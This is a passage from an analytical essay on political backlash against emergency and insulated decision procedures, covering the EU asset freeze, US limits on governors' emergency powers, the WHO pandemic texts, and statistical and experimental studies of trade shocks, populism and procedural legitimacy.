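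In March, Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reported that Russia's central bank had asked the EU's General Court to annul the freeze. The Commission told Ukrinform that it was fully confident the freeze was legal. Such cases often take well over a year. In September 2026 the General Court dismissed a separate Hungarian suit over spending the interest on the assets. It found that the suit concerned foreign policy choices outside its jurisdiction (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026). Presenting the freeze as an economic measure removed the vetoes, but by that reasoning it may also have made the freeze easier to challenge in court.

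### How American states cut back their governors' powers

The pandemic affected daily life far more than any of these EU measures. The law professor Gregory Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), describes how American governors used their emergency powers and then lost some of them. All fifty declared an emergency, 43 ordered residents to stay at home, and nearly all closed schools and restricted businesses. They also postponed non-urgent surgery, stopped evictions, released some prisoners and suspended licensing rules to let more people provide health care. These measures were popular at first, and governors had much higher approval ratings than the president.

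Opponents of pandemic emergency orders in the United States filed about 1,000 lawsuits, but judges mostly upheld the orders. State legislatures had more success. In 2020 and 2021 their members introduced more than 750 bills on emergency powers, and fifteen states enacted limits on their governors. In Michigan, a sixteenth state, the state Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency law by four votes to three. These sixteen states have about 43 per cent of the US population.

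| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| A time limit unless the legislature agrees to an extension | 21 days in Montana, 30 in Kentucky, 90 in Ohio |
| Power to cancel a governor's orders | A council of legislative leaders in Kansas |
| A ban on certain measures | In Texas, only the legislature may restrict business operations |
| An amendment to the state constitution | In Pennsylvania, emergencies last 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and it can end them without the governor's signature |

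Schwab calls this an overcorrection. He distinguishes rules that make a governor justify an emergency from rules that leave the state unable to respond to one, and puts most of the new laws in the second group. Forty states have part-time legislatures, whose members have other jobs and may be unable to meet quickly. He imagines a wildfire in Montana that is still burning when the 21 days run out, with too few legislators in the capital to vote. A lapsed declaration may also put federal disaster aid at risk. He also objects that the legislature must often approve or end the whole emergency, so it cannot keep the useful orders and drop the bad ones.

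His remaining argument, a political one, is that Republican legislatures, some of them elected from gerrymandered districts, took powers from Democratic governors elected statewide. His main example is Pennsylvania, where he had been general counsel. The legislature could not override the governor's vetoes, so it put a constitutional amendment to voters in a low-turnout primary in May 2021. The amendment passed by about 52 per cent to 48, and legislators soon used it to end the pandemic emergency.

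This account fits Pennsylvania better than it fits the whole group. Of the fifteen states whose legislatures imposed limits, only Kansas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania had a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor in 2021. Republicans held both the governorship and the legislature in eleven states, and Democrats held both in New York. In Ohio, Republican legislators overrode a Republican governor's veto. Partisanship surely mattered, but it does not explain why so many legislatures restrained governors of their own party.

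There is a good case for the cutbacks, and Schwab himself grants that much of the legislators' concern was justified. Most emergency laws were written for floods and hurricanes, which end quickly, but governors used them to make economic and social policy for months or years. In Pennsylvania, before the amendment, a governor could keep renewing an emergency unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto, so a governor and just over a third of one chamber could continue emergency rule against the wishes of all the other legislators. A time limit requires those who want to continue to win a majority, which elected representatives can reasonably demand before a governor keeps churches or schools closed for another season.

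Some of the laws Schwab groups together also meet his own standards. He accepts limits of 60 to 90 days with simple extensions, which covers Ohio's 90 days. Arkansas allows 60 days for a public health emergency and treats an extension as approved unless a legislative council blocks it. His criticism is most persuasive against the shortest limits and bans on particular measures, because nobody can know in advance which measures the next emergency will require.

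His predictions of paralysis are still mostly hypothetical, and he leaves the question of whether the new limits have made responses worse to later research. Pennsylvania offers a little evidence on each side. In 2021 the governor's emergency declaration over opioid deaths lapsed because the legislature would not extend it. Two years later, when part of a motorway collapsed in Philadelphia, the state reopened the road in twelve days, well within the limit.

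Schwab proposes that a long emergency should automatically bring the legislature into session, that governors should report regularly, and that legislators should be able to cancel individual orders while leaving the emergency in place. After about six months, voters could decide in a referendum whether the strictest measures should continue. Connecticut already had something like the regular reporting and the power to cancel orders, with a bipartisan committee that reviewed declarations and helped turn some orders into ordinary laws.

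### The campaign against the WHO's pandemic texts

While American legislatures were restraining their governors, the World Health Organization (WHO) was working on a new pandemic agreement and on amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Its member states adopted the amendments in June 2024 and the agreement in May 2025. A campaign against both on grounds of national sovereignty began in 2022 and spread through several countries. In Britain, more than 150,000 people signed a petition demanding a referendum before the government signed any pandemic treaty.

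The final texts do not let the WHO order lockdowns, require vaccinations or overrule national governments, although campaigners claimed that it would be able to. The agreement expressly denies the WHO any authority to change national laws, impose lockdowns or require vaccinations. Under the amended regulations, its emergency recommendations are still non-binding.

As with ACTA, some of the alarm came from earlier drafts. One government had proposed deleting "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations, and another proposal would have committed countries to following them. Negotiators dropped both ideas, but people who had read about them in 2022 could honestly believe in 2024 that they were still in the text. That mistake was easier to excuse than the claims about compulsory vaccination.

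The campaign's complaint about the amendment procedure was more accurate, and a person could reasonably share it without believing anything false about lockdowns. Amendments to the regulations bind a country unless its government rejects them in time, so no legislature has to approve them. Most countries had until 19 July 2025 to reject the new ones. The negotiators had settled the final wording only days before the vote, although the regulations require the WHO to circulate proposed amendments four months ahead. The WHO's defenders answered that it had circulated the original proposals long before, and that the final wording was based on them. In the United States, all 49 Republican senators asked President Biden to submit any pandemic agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds vote.

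On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating on the pandemic agreement and the amendments to the International Health Regulations. His government formally rejected the amendments on 18 July, one day before the deadline. The health department gave as one reason a false claim from the campaign, that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns. Italy also rejected them. WHO member states had approved the pandemic agreement in May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It opens for signature only after they adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, and it takes effect after 60 countries have ratified it.

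### Which emergencies left a lasting backlash

| Case | Duration | Visible harm | Later approval by legislatures | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to Greece | Eight years | Output fell by about a quarter | Yes, under threat of default | Mainly Greeks, with some risk to the lenders' taxpayers |
| SAFE loans | Until 2030 | Little so far | None from the European Parliament | Borrowing countries, over decades |
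| Freeze on Russian assets | No end date | Little for most Europeans | None from the European Parliament | Russia, with much of the risk on Belgium |
| Governors' orders | Weeks to more than two years | Closed schools and businesses, lost jobs | Varied by state | Nearly everyone, but especially small firms, low-paid workers and parents |
| WHO texts | Permanent where in force | None from the texts themselves | Often not required for the amendments | Governments, mostly for preparations |

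The Greek loans and the governors' orders caused the most visible harm, and both continued long after the initial urgency had passed. Their political effects have also lasted. Greece's old party system broke up, and more than a dozen states still have their new limits on governors. SAFE and the asset freeze took at least as much power from those who normally hold it, but the resulting disputes have mostly been among politicians and lawyers. For instance, more than fifty Romanian deputies challenged their country's law on using SAFE, and the constitutional court rejected their case in June 2026 (European Pravda, 2026).

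The benefit of later legislative approval is harder to see. The Greek parliament approved all three programmes, but this did little to calm opposition, probably because its members had no tolerable alternative. Approval might work better when legislators can realistically refuse. Connecticut's committee seems to have helped, but Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, so the two might have cooperated without it.

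The harm that emergency measures cause is also easier to see than the harm they prevent. A restaurant owner knows that the governor's order closed her restaurant, but someone who would have caught the virus there does not know that the order protected him. A successful emergency measure can therefore leave more people aware of what they lost than of what they gained, even if the gains were larger.

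The WHO texts are an exception to the pattern, because they provoked a large backlash without having harmed anyone. The 2005 revision of the same regulations helps explain why. In that revision, the WHO's member states gave its director-general the power to declare international health emergencies, and the same rule applied that a country is bound unless it opts out. The United States, under a Republican president, accepted the revision with a reservation about the powers of its states, and few members of the public objected. The rule was no more democratic in 2005 than in 2024, but in between people had lived through lockdowns, and many had come to distrust the officials who ordered them.

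## Statistical studies of votes and trust

Campaigners against trade agreements, bailouts and pandemic rules complained about both procedure and losses, but speeches and petitions do not show how many votes either complaint changed. Researchers would have to compare people who suffered similar losses under different procedures to find out. Most of the careful statistical work instead compares people who suffered different losses under the same procedure.

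### Chinese imports and American elections

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010. Imports hurt some places in the United States much more than others, depending on what the local factories made. Autor, Dorn and colleagues used these differences to study how the rise in imports affected American politics in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020).

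Suppose two towns have 10,000 workers each. In one, 1,500 make furniture, and in the other, 1,500 process food. If Chinese firms take another 8 per cent of the American furniture market and none of the food market, the first town's exposure rises by 1.2 points (15 per cent of 8) and the second's does not rise. Both towns are equally industrial, so if they later vote differently, a general change in the politics of factory towns is unlikely to be the reason.

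Imports also rise when Americans are buying more of everything, which helps local factories. To isolate the part of the increase that came from Chinese firms becoming more competitive, the researchers looked at what China sold in the same years to eight other rich countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan. If Chinese furniture sales surged there too, the cause was probably in China. They used those foreign increases to predict each American area's exposure, and controlled for its region, population, industries and earlier presidential votes.

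The table compares a district more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter of them. (The last two rows compare local areas instead of districts.)

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | Barely |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | No |
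| Turnout, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | Yes |
| Donations from the most left-wing third of donors, 2002–2010 | +35% | Yes |
| Donations from the middle third | +12% | No |
| Donations from the most right-wing third | +23% | Not quite |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5 points | Barely |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1 point | Not quite |

Autor and colleagues found signs that Republicans gained votes in close districts, where a few points can win a seat, and lost them in safe ones, where the losses didn't change who won. This may explain why the first two rows look inconsistent. These estimates were also imprecise. Even the headline figure of 11.8 points has a margin of error that runs from about zero to 23, and the researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Yi Che and colleagues studied presidential elections from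 1992 to 2008 and found that exposure to Chinese trade seemed to hurt Republican candidates.

Exposure helped conservative Republicans in majority-white areas. In other areas, it made liberal Democrats about 21 points more likely to win, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. The researchers suspect that hardship strengthens people's attachment to their own group and that politicians then exploit this by inflaming wedge issues. They could not distinguish this from the simpler explanation that groups compete for shrinking public funds.

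None of these results measures anger at how governments make trade agreements. Every district was under the same trade rules, so comparing districts cannot show what effect the rules had. If fast track had made all Americans a little angrier, the differences between districts would have stayed the same.

American voters seem to have reacted to trade losses that owed little to fast track's ban on amendments. The surge in imports followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and Congress's decision in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations. Fast track had lapsed by then, so Congress used an ordinary bill that senators were free to amend, although the administration had negotiated the underlying deal with China in private.

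### The Brexit vote and western Europe

Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, applied much the same method to the referendum on leaving the EU. They divided Great Britain into 167 regions and measured each one's exposure from its mix of industries in 1989 and the growth of Chinese imports from 1990 to 2007. To isolate the part of that growth caused by conditions in China, they used China's sales to the United States. They compared regions only within the same part of the country, so that differences such as Scotland's distinct politics could not distort the result.

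A region whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical region and a fairly hard-hit one) gave Leave almost 2 points more of the vote. In Wales, the method predicts a gap of 4.5 points between Cardiff, which had little exposure, and the Gwent Valleys, which had a lot. The actual gap was 16 points, so most of it had other causes. Still, an effect of 2 points is important because Leave won with only 51.9 per cent.

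Service workers, whose jobs do not compete with Chinese factories, reacted to Chinese imports about as strongly as others in the same region, though retired people were an exception. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig 2018), the published version of the study, concludes that voters tended to react to their region's economy whatever their own situation. This makes material loss and grievance harder to separate, because a teacher in a declining town may have lost no income but still believe that someone in power let the town down.

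The 2016 version of Colantone and Stanig's study found no link between the number of immigrants in a region and its support for Leave. The published version found one, but only for immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU. People's attitudes to immigration predicted their votes very well, and once Colantone and Stanig accounted for these attitudes, import exposure predicted little more. But import exposure had itself made those attitudes more hostile. One reading is that imports damaged local economies and people blamed immigrants for the damage.

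Soon after the referendum, Colantone and Stanig's *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?* suggested that Leave voters might want to leave the World Trade Organization or the global economy more than the EU, but its data cannot show this. Leave voters themselves gave a different reason in a large poll by Lord Ashcroft on the day of the vote. In that poll, 49 per cent of them said their main motive was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK, while 33 per cent chose control over immigration and borders. This is the closest the Brexit evidence comes to showing a procedural grievance, though it concerns who makes decisions more than how openly they make them. Some respondents may also have been repeating the campaign slogan "take back control".

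The two were more cautious in their longer paper, where they called themselves "to an extent agnostic" about why imports led people to vote Leave. They thought a Leave vote could have been a protest against the government and big business, against international integration, or against immigration.

In Britain, unlike America, the losses coincided with an insulated procedure. The EU set the tariffs on Chinese goods, so voters in Leicester, the most exposed region, could not elect a British government with the power to raise them. Peter Mair's theory predicts that such voters will turn against the EU itself. But voters in central London, the least exposed area, had no more control over tariffs, so comparing the two areas measures the effect of imports under EU control. It cannot show whether Leicester's voters would have been less angry if Parliament had set the tariffs. The American results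 suggest that domestic control would not have prevented a reaction, since Americans could elect a president who promised tariffs and voting in the exposed districts still shifted.

The pattern extends beyond Britain. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied elections in 15 western European countries from 1988 to 2007, again using Chinese sales to the United States to isolate the shock. In a summary of the article, Stanig and Colantone (2018) call globalisation "a key determinant" of the rise in support for radical-right parties, a rise they say began in the 1990s. Their data end before the euro crisis. Zürn thinks few voters noticed the power of unelected institutions before that crisis. If he is right, anger at those institutions can explain little of the rise that Colantone and Stanig measured.

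### Bailouts, the euro and distrust of officials

Studies of the euro crisis can examine objections to procedure more directly because some governments lost much more control over policy than others. Klaus Armingeon and Kai Guthmann's *Democracy in Crisis?* (2014) used surveys from 26 EU countries between 2007 and 2011 and found that support for national democracy fell most where people thought the economy was doing badly and where international lenders had intervened in national policy. The second finding is what one would expect if people objected to the procedure, since Greek voters could change their government but not the memorandum that set the lenders' conditions.

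Lenders intervened in only a few countries, all of them already in deep economic trouble, so no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of the humiliation of taking orders from that of the unemployment that came with them. Spain is a useful comparison because satisfaction with democracy had already fallen sharply there before 2012, when it had no bailout programme. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the European Central Bank had privately pressed the Spanish government for reforms in August 2011.

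*Global Crises and Populism* (2019), by Luigi Guiso, Helios Herrera, Massimo Morelli and Tommaso Sonno, has a better design for this question because it compares the effects of the same kind of shock under different institutions. The economists predicted that globalisation and the financial crisis would help populist parties more inside the euro area, where governments could not devalue their currency or set their own interest rates, than outside it, and their data supported this. So the institutions seem to matter as well as the losses. But the economists attribute the difference to voters' frustration with governments that could not respond well to the shocks. In Scharpf's terms, that is mostly a complaint about output rather than procedure, since better economic results could have satisfied these voters even if the central bank in Frankfurt had kept its powers.

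Gratton and Lee's model of mistrust predicts that people who doubt their public servants will support parties that promise to remove them. To test this in individual voters, they used European survey data from 2017 to 2022 to check whether people with less confidence in the civil service were more likely to support an anti-elite party. They counted a party as anti-elite if political scientists had rated it highly for rhetoric against elites and for wanting the people to decide important questions directly. These parties include the Alternative for Germany and Italy's Five Star Movement, but also the Portuguese Communist Party.

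Respondents rated their confidence in the civil service on a four-point scale, from a great deal to none at all. Each step down was associated with an increase of about 5.8 in support for anti-elite parties when Gratton and Lee controlled for opinions on competition, privatisation and the role of government. The increase fell to about 2.3 when they also controlled for left-right ideology, views on inequality, and confidence in parties and parliament. If these figures are percentage points, as their size suggests, the second estimate means that someone with no confidence in the civil service was about 7 points more likely to support such a party than someone with a great deal, other things being equal.

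In the same comparison, low confidence in parliament had a coefficient of about 5.5, more than twice as large. This counts against the idea that populist voters mainly resent unelected power, because they elect parliament. They may distrust government in general, without distinguishing insulated officials from elected politicians.

The figures are only correlations, as Gratton and Lee say, and some supporters may have learned their distrust from the parties. Confidence in the civil service is also a poor measure of grievances about procedure, because a person can lose it over a closed negotiation or a late passport. Gratton and Lee cite Italian research in which bad municipal government increased support for the Five Star Movement. Those voters were reacting to poor services, which can also occur under an open and fully elected local government.

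The survey analysis also does not count material losses, since a respondent's opinion on privatisation does not show whether her employer closed. Adding losses would help, but it would not fully separate their effect from that of distrust. Gratton and Lee point out that Chinese imports reduced the revenue of American local governments and the services they could offer. If a factory closes, the town cuts its services, and residents then lose faith in officials, researchers cannot cleanly attribute the populist vote to either the closure or the distrust, because the closure partly caused the distrust.

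### Bartels on leaders and parties

In *The populist phantom*, Bartels (2025) doubts that voters have become much angrier, which is the change all of these studies try to explain. He argues that public opinion on most of the issues populists campaign on has been roughly stable for decades, and that Europeans have become friendlier to immigrants since 2000. Right-wing populist parties have gained on average less than half a percentage point of the vote per year over the same period. He thinks they succeed when they have capable leaders, when the established parties collapse, or when the electoral system helps them.

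Bartels supports his argument with countries where discontent and populist votes do not match. The Swiss People's Party has won 25 to 30 per cent of the vote in six consecutive elections, more than any other populist party in western Europe, although the Swiss are unusually satisfied with their politicians, economy and democracy. Few people anywhere have more say over legislation than Swiss citizens, who can force a national vote on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures. This makes Switzerland even stronger evidence against the theory that insulation causes backlash than Bartels suggests.

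Bartels uses Spain as the opposite example. Unemployment reached 26 per cent in the euro crisis, but no right-wing populist party of any size emerged. Vox broke through only in 2019, when the economy had recovered and the conservative People's Party was discredited by corruption convictions and its handling of Catalonia. This example is less convincing because he considers only the right. Podemos, a new left-wing party that Gratton and Lee class as anti-elite, won about a fifth of the Spanish vote in 2015, so the crisis did produce a revolt against the elite, but it came from the left.

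Bartels also thinks opinion often follows leaders. In 2014, 10 per cent of Republicans had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin, and by December 2016, after more than a year of Trump's praise, 37 per cent did. He argues that ordinary voters have never cared very much about democratic procedure. In 2022, Republican members of Congress who had supported or condoned the effort to overturn the 2020 election did about as well in contested general elections as those who had not. This is fairly direct evidence, since the members' conduct had done their constituents no material harm, and it suggests that procedure hardly affects votes. But these voters were judging their own party in a polarised country, and they might be less forgiving of a procedure they associate with their opponents.

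One of his examples, however, suggests that exclusion from power can reduce satisfaction with democracy without an economic shock such as a factory closure. After Sweden's 2018 election, the other parties negotiated for more than four months to keep the Sweden Democrats out of power. Surveys over the six months after the election recorded a substantial fall in satisfaction with democracy among people who had voted for the party. Supporters of any losing party tend to be less satisfied, but these voters became more dissatisfied as it grew clearer that their party's seats would bring it no influence.

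### Rising anger or better mobilisation

If insulation or economic loss creates new anger, attitudes should worsen before populist votes rise, and worsen most in the places or groups that lost the most money or control. If Bartels is right, attitudes should be much the same before and after a populist breakthrough, votes should jump when a new leader or party appears, and supporters should adopt the leader's complaints afterwards. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by surveying the same people repeatedly, starting before any party has taken up the issue, but not with a single survey like the one Gratton and Lee used.

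The American import data contain some evidence for each side. Bartels relies largely on averages, which can hide large changes. Autor and colleagues report that the average American moved by only 0.3 between 2004 and 2015 on a scale of political beliefs from −10 to +10, but the share of people near the centre fell from 49 to 38 per cent. Trump's speeches cannot easily explain why districts that made furniture changed more than districts that processed food, since people in both kinds of district could hear them.

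The timing, however, fits Bartels's account rather well. By 2008 most of the growth in imports was over, and exposed areas had already turned towards Fox News. But they did not become more likely to elect Republicans until 2010, when the Tea Party movement gave angry conservatives new candidates. The financial crisis and Obama's election may also have contributed to that change. The discontent seems to have existed for some years before anyone turned it into seats. Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*, likewise expect the future of economic nationalist movements to depend on what parties offer as well as on economic shocks.

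Bartels's argument therefore does not rule out a divider. He attributes populist gains partly to "more effective mobilisation of longstanding discontents", and a divider could do the mobilising. It would only have to persuade people who already think closed procedures are wrong to abandon their allies over the procedure. The House results suggest that this need not involve many people, because exposure to imports changed who won seats but hardly changed the parties' overall vote shares.

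His evidence also suggests why the task might be difficult. Republicans changed their minds about Putin because their party's leader did. An anonymous account or a foreign government lacks that authority and would probably need a politician or party with a following to take up the complaint.

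## Experiments on process, secrecy and acceptance

Election results cannot separate anger about lost jobs from anger about how the government made its trade policy, but experiments that vary only the procedure can. Some experimenters also vary the decision to compare the effect of the procedure with the effect of getting the decision one wants.

### Who decides and what they decide

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reported 28 experiments from Sweden. Participants first said which decision they wanted. They then learned what the decision was and how it was made, for example through a referendum, a vote of elected politicians or a ruling by expert officials, and rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. Most participants were high school students, but a few experiments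 used adults, and one used a random national sample.

Nine of the experiments involved real money. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The researchers chose at random how each class would decide.

The table shows six of the 28 experiments. An effect of 1 would move a person from the bottom of the acceptance scale to the top. All the outcome effects are clearly different from zero, but among the procedural effects, only those with an asterisk are.

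| Decision | Participants | Procedures compared | Effect of procedure | Effect of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on religious symbols in schools | 312 adult travellers | Referendum or experts | 0.10* | 0.40 |
| Ban on religious symbols in schools | 299 adult travellers | Referendum or elected politicians | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Real money for charity or a celebration | 202 students | Class vote or experts | 0.04 | 0.18 |
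| Real money for charity or a celebration | 118 students | Experts, with or without a prior discussion | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Real money for charity or a celebration | 210 students | Fair vote or rigged vote | 0.14* | 0.25 |
| Local ban on begging | 1,001 adults, national sample | Referendum or elected politicians | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Participants rated their acceptance from 1 to 7. In the national sample, getting their way raised the average rating by about 2.5 points, while holding a referendum instead of a council vote raised it by 0.14 points, equivalent to one person in seven moving up a single point.

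The outcome had a larger effect than the procedure in all 28 experiments. Across the 27 main experiments, which exclude the national sample, the simple average effect was 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The procedural effect was clearly different from zero in only seven. Most of the larger procedural effects came from comparisons with a referendum, which governments can seldom offer. Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or elected politicians had decided.

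The procedure had more influence on whether people thought the process was fair. In the first experiment in the table, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.29 compared with a decision by experts, and getting one's way raised it by 0.20. So people noticed and cared about the procedure, but mostly accepted or rejected the decision for other reasons.

In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people also saw the same process as less fair when they lost. The Swedish results suggest that disliking a decision can lead people to believe sincerely that the procedure was unfair. This may be a kinder explanation for objections to the secrecy of the Pacific trade agreement than Orrin Hatch's suspicion that opponents were using it as an excuse.

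Rigging the vote came closest to mattering as much as the outcome. After a class voted, the experimenters sided with the losing option and made everyone vote again. Even then, getting one's way had nearly twice the effect of an honest vote. Irish voters also voted twice on the Treaty of Nice, rejecting it in 2001 and voting again the next year.

Other researchers have also found that outcomes matter a great deal. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen (2017) reports two survey experiments with the general population, in which people considered a decision much more acceptable if it went their way. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer reports a similar result for AI systems that allocate resources. In an online experiment with 929 participants, a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people accepted the system and thought it fair.

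### Secret trade talks

The Swedish experiments mostly varied who decided, but critics of trade agreements complain more about secrecy. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* (Juhl and Hilpert, 2019) tested the effect of secrecy on 2,575 people in a representative German panel. In July 2017, the survey asked half of them to imagine that the European Union and Australia had reached a trade agreement, and the other half to imagine an environmental agreement. Everyone in the trade group read that the German economy would probably benefit and that environmental organisations feared more air pollution.

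A third of the respondents learned nothing else. Another third read that the public had full access to information about every step of the talks and that all proposals went online immediately. The rest read that the public had no access and that the results went online only after the talks had ended. All respondents then rated the agreement from 1, "very bad", to 6, "very good". The table shows the share who gave it at least a 4.

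| What respondents read about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| The talks were open | 56% | 76% |
| The talks were secret | 36% | 57% |

Openness gave the trade agreement a majority, and secrecy took it away. For both subjects, the gap between open and secret talks was about 20 points. The subject itself mattered more. Among people who read nothing about the talks, the environmental agreement was 32 points more popular than the trade agreement, and even after secret talks it did about as well as a trade agreement that the negotiators had discussed in the open. (This is only a rough comparison of process with outcome, because Juhl and Hilpert did not vary how good each agreement was.)

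The effect of secrecy in Germany looks much larger than the effects of procedure in Sweden. One likely reason is that the Swedish participants knew exactly what the decision was, a ban on begging, whether a council or a referendum adopted it. A "comprehensive trade agreement" could contain almost anything, so secrecy gave the German respondents a reason to suspect the worst. Juhl and Hilpert themselves argue that an undesirable clause is more likely to get into the text when fewer people are watching.

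They describe the effect as independent of the agreement's substance, because everyone read the same description. But respondents may still have imagined different agreements, so some of what looks like objection to the procedure in this experiment may be suspicion about the content. Voters would have the same suspicion outside the survey, because real trade agreements run to thousands of pages that hardly any of them will read.

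The questions also differed. The Swedes said whether they would accept and comply with a decision, while the Germans rated how good an agreement was. A person can think an agreement is rather bad and still accept it as law.

Sometimes a decision procedure is part of an agreement's content. *Who settles disputes?*, a German survey experiment on different versions of the transatlantic trade agreement, found that how the treaty would settle disputes was critical to public support. The tribunals that Europeans marched against in 2015 were both a treaty provision and an insulated procedure, since private arbitrators would have decided cases that might otherwise have gone to court.

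### How many people secrecy turns away

In Juhl and Hilpert's results, about 559 of every 1,000 people rate the trade agreement positively when the talks are open, and about 358 do when the talks are secret. By this rough estimate, secrecy reduces the number who approve by about 200, with a margin of error from about 136 to 264.

Before the experiment, respondents had said whether they personally benefited from globalisation. Those who said yes are the "winners" here. For them and for everyone else, Juhl and Hilpert give only average ratings, which combine the trade and environmental agreements, so the estimate takes a few steps:

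1. Compared with winners who read nothing about the talks, winners rated an open agreement 0.18 higher and a secret one 0.36 lower. The gap between open and secret is 0.54.
2. For everyone else the figures are 0.10 and 0.44, which also add up to 0.54.
3. Among all respondents, the gap was 0.54 as well, and it went with a fall of about 20 points in positive ratings.
4. If the same gap has the same effect in each group, secrecy turns about 200 of every 1,000 winners against the agreement, and about 200 of every 1,000 others.

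The same method gives somewhat different numbers if people would otherwise have heard nothing about the process, which is probably the more common situation.

| Change in what people hear | Winners who turn against the agreement, per 1,000 | Others who do, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From open talks to secret talks | About 200 | About 200 |
| From nothing to secret talks | About 125 | About 155 |

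The difference in the second row is well within the margin of error. The estimate also assumes that both groups have similar shares of people near the middle of the scale, where a small shift turns a positive rating negative. The figures are net, so a few people may have moved the other way.

### Whether losers react more strongly

On these numbers, secrecy did not reduce support mainly among the losers from globalisation. Compared with people who read nothing about the talks, skilled workers and university graduates rated a secret agreement 0.58 lower, while people without such qualifications rated it 0.27 lower. The margins of error for these two figures do not overlap, but the gap is small. Juhl and Hilpert count the better educated as likely winners from globalisation, so secrecy may have reduced support most among people who stood to gain from it.

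The Swedish experiments define winning more directly, as getting the decision one asked for. Esaiasson and colleagues tested whether an unwelcome decision bothered people less when they considered the process fair, and found no sign that it did.

Three survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom, with 3,000 respondents each, provide some evidence on the other side. They concerned agreements to reduce air pollution that crosses borders, and varied how countries reached and carried out an agreement and how effective, costly and advantageous it would be. Information about the process and information about the results both affected support. Promising better results hardly changed how people judged the process, but people were less tolerant of poor results when the process was also poor. However, a weak agreement is bad for everyone, so a poor result here is not quite the same as one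 side losing.

Someone trying to divide the coalition behind a policy would prefer its winners to care about the procedure. If only losers minded secrecy, an attack on it would mostly reach people who already opposed the policy, and the coalition would stay together. Juhl and Hilpert's results suggest that some of the coalition's natural supporters would leave. But the Swedish results suggest that people who know exactly what they are getting, and want it, will mostly put up with the procedure.

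### Stealth democracy

In their 2002 book *Stealth Democracy*, the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans do not want a larger role in politics. They find political decision-making tedious and would happily leave it to others who do it well, but they deeply resent decision-makers who seem to be fooling them or serving themselves. They want democratic controls that stay out of sight until something goes wrong, hence the title.

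This would explain much of the record. Hardly anyone protests against trilogues, which most people see as officials doing their jobs. Bernie Sanders got a much better response when he charged that corporations had written the trade agreements for their own benefit. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, his audience may have cared less about reading the draft themselves than about knowing that nobody was using the secrecy to cheat them.

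Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, tested one part of the theory. If people want democratic control mainly when things go badly, they should care more about the process when performance is poor. The three researchers surveyed 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Respondents imagined that the authorities were setting up a commission to plan a new underground line or a similar project, and chose between two versions of it, three times over. The versions differed at random in five ways:

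- whether the members were directly elected, local government delegates or independent experts
- whether everything was public, or only the final decisions
- how far the project went over budget
- whether the commission decided by majority or unanimously
- whether its decisions needed the approval of local authorities

Budget performance mattered most to respondents, who were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that went over budget by at most 10 per cent than one that went over by 20 to 30 per cent. They also preferred elected members to experts or delegates and favoured openness over secrecy, but these effects were smaller. Neither preference grew stronger when the overrun was larger, and people wanted some democratic control even over a commission that kept to its budget.

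That is a real problem for the idea that citizens ignore procedure while things go well. It is less of a problem for the theory's other half, about resentment, because Hibbing and Theiss-Morse thought people were especially sensitive to self-dealing, and a commission that overspends by 30 per cent may be incompetent without being corrupt. They were also writing about Americans, whom the survey did not cover.

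In *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, Strebel and colleagues found that a commission's membership mattered more when the commission could act without the approval of local authorities, but its openness did not matter more. People seem to want more say over who sits on a body that can act alone, but no more information than usual about its meetings.

Europeans also seem to agree more about openness than about who should have power. In survey experiments with 12,000 people in six EU countries, Eurosceptics and supporters of the EU disagreed about reforms that would change the balance of power, for instance between the EU and its member states. Both camps largely favoured reforms that would give citizens more say, improve results or make the process fairer (throughput legitimacy). Someone trying to divide the public would therefore gain more from a dispute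 over who decides than from one over whether the minutes are public.

### Giving reasons after a closed meeting

Opening a process to scrutiny can have drawbacks, and it does not always make people happier with the process. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) asked people to judge how representatives in a school had made decisions that affected everyday life there. They varied how much people learned about the process and measured whether people accepted how the decisions were made, rather than whether they accepted the decisions themselves.

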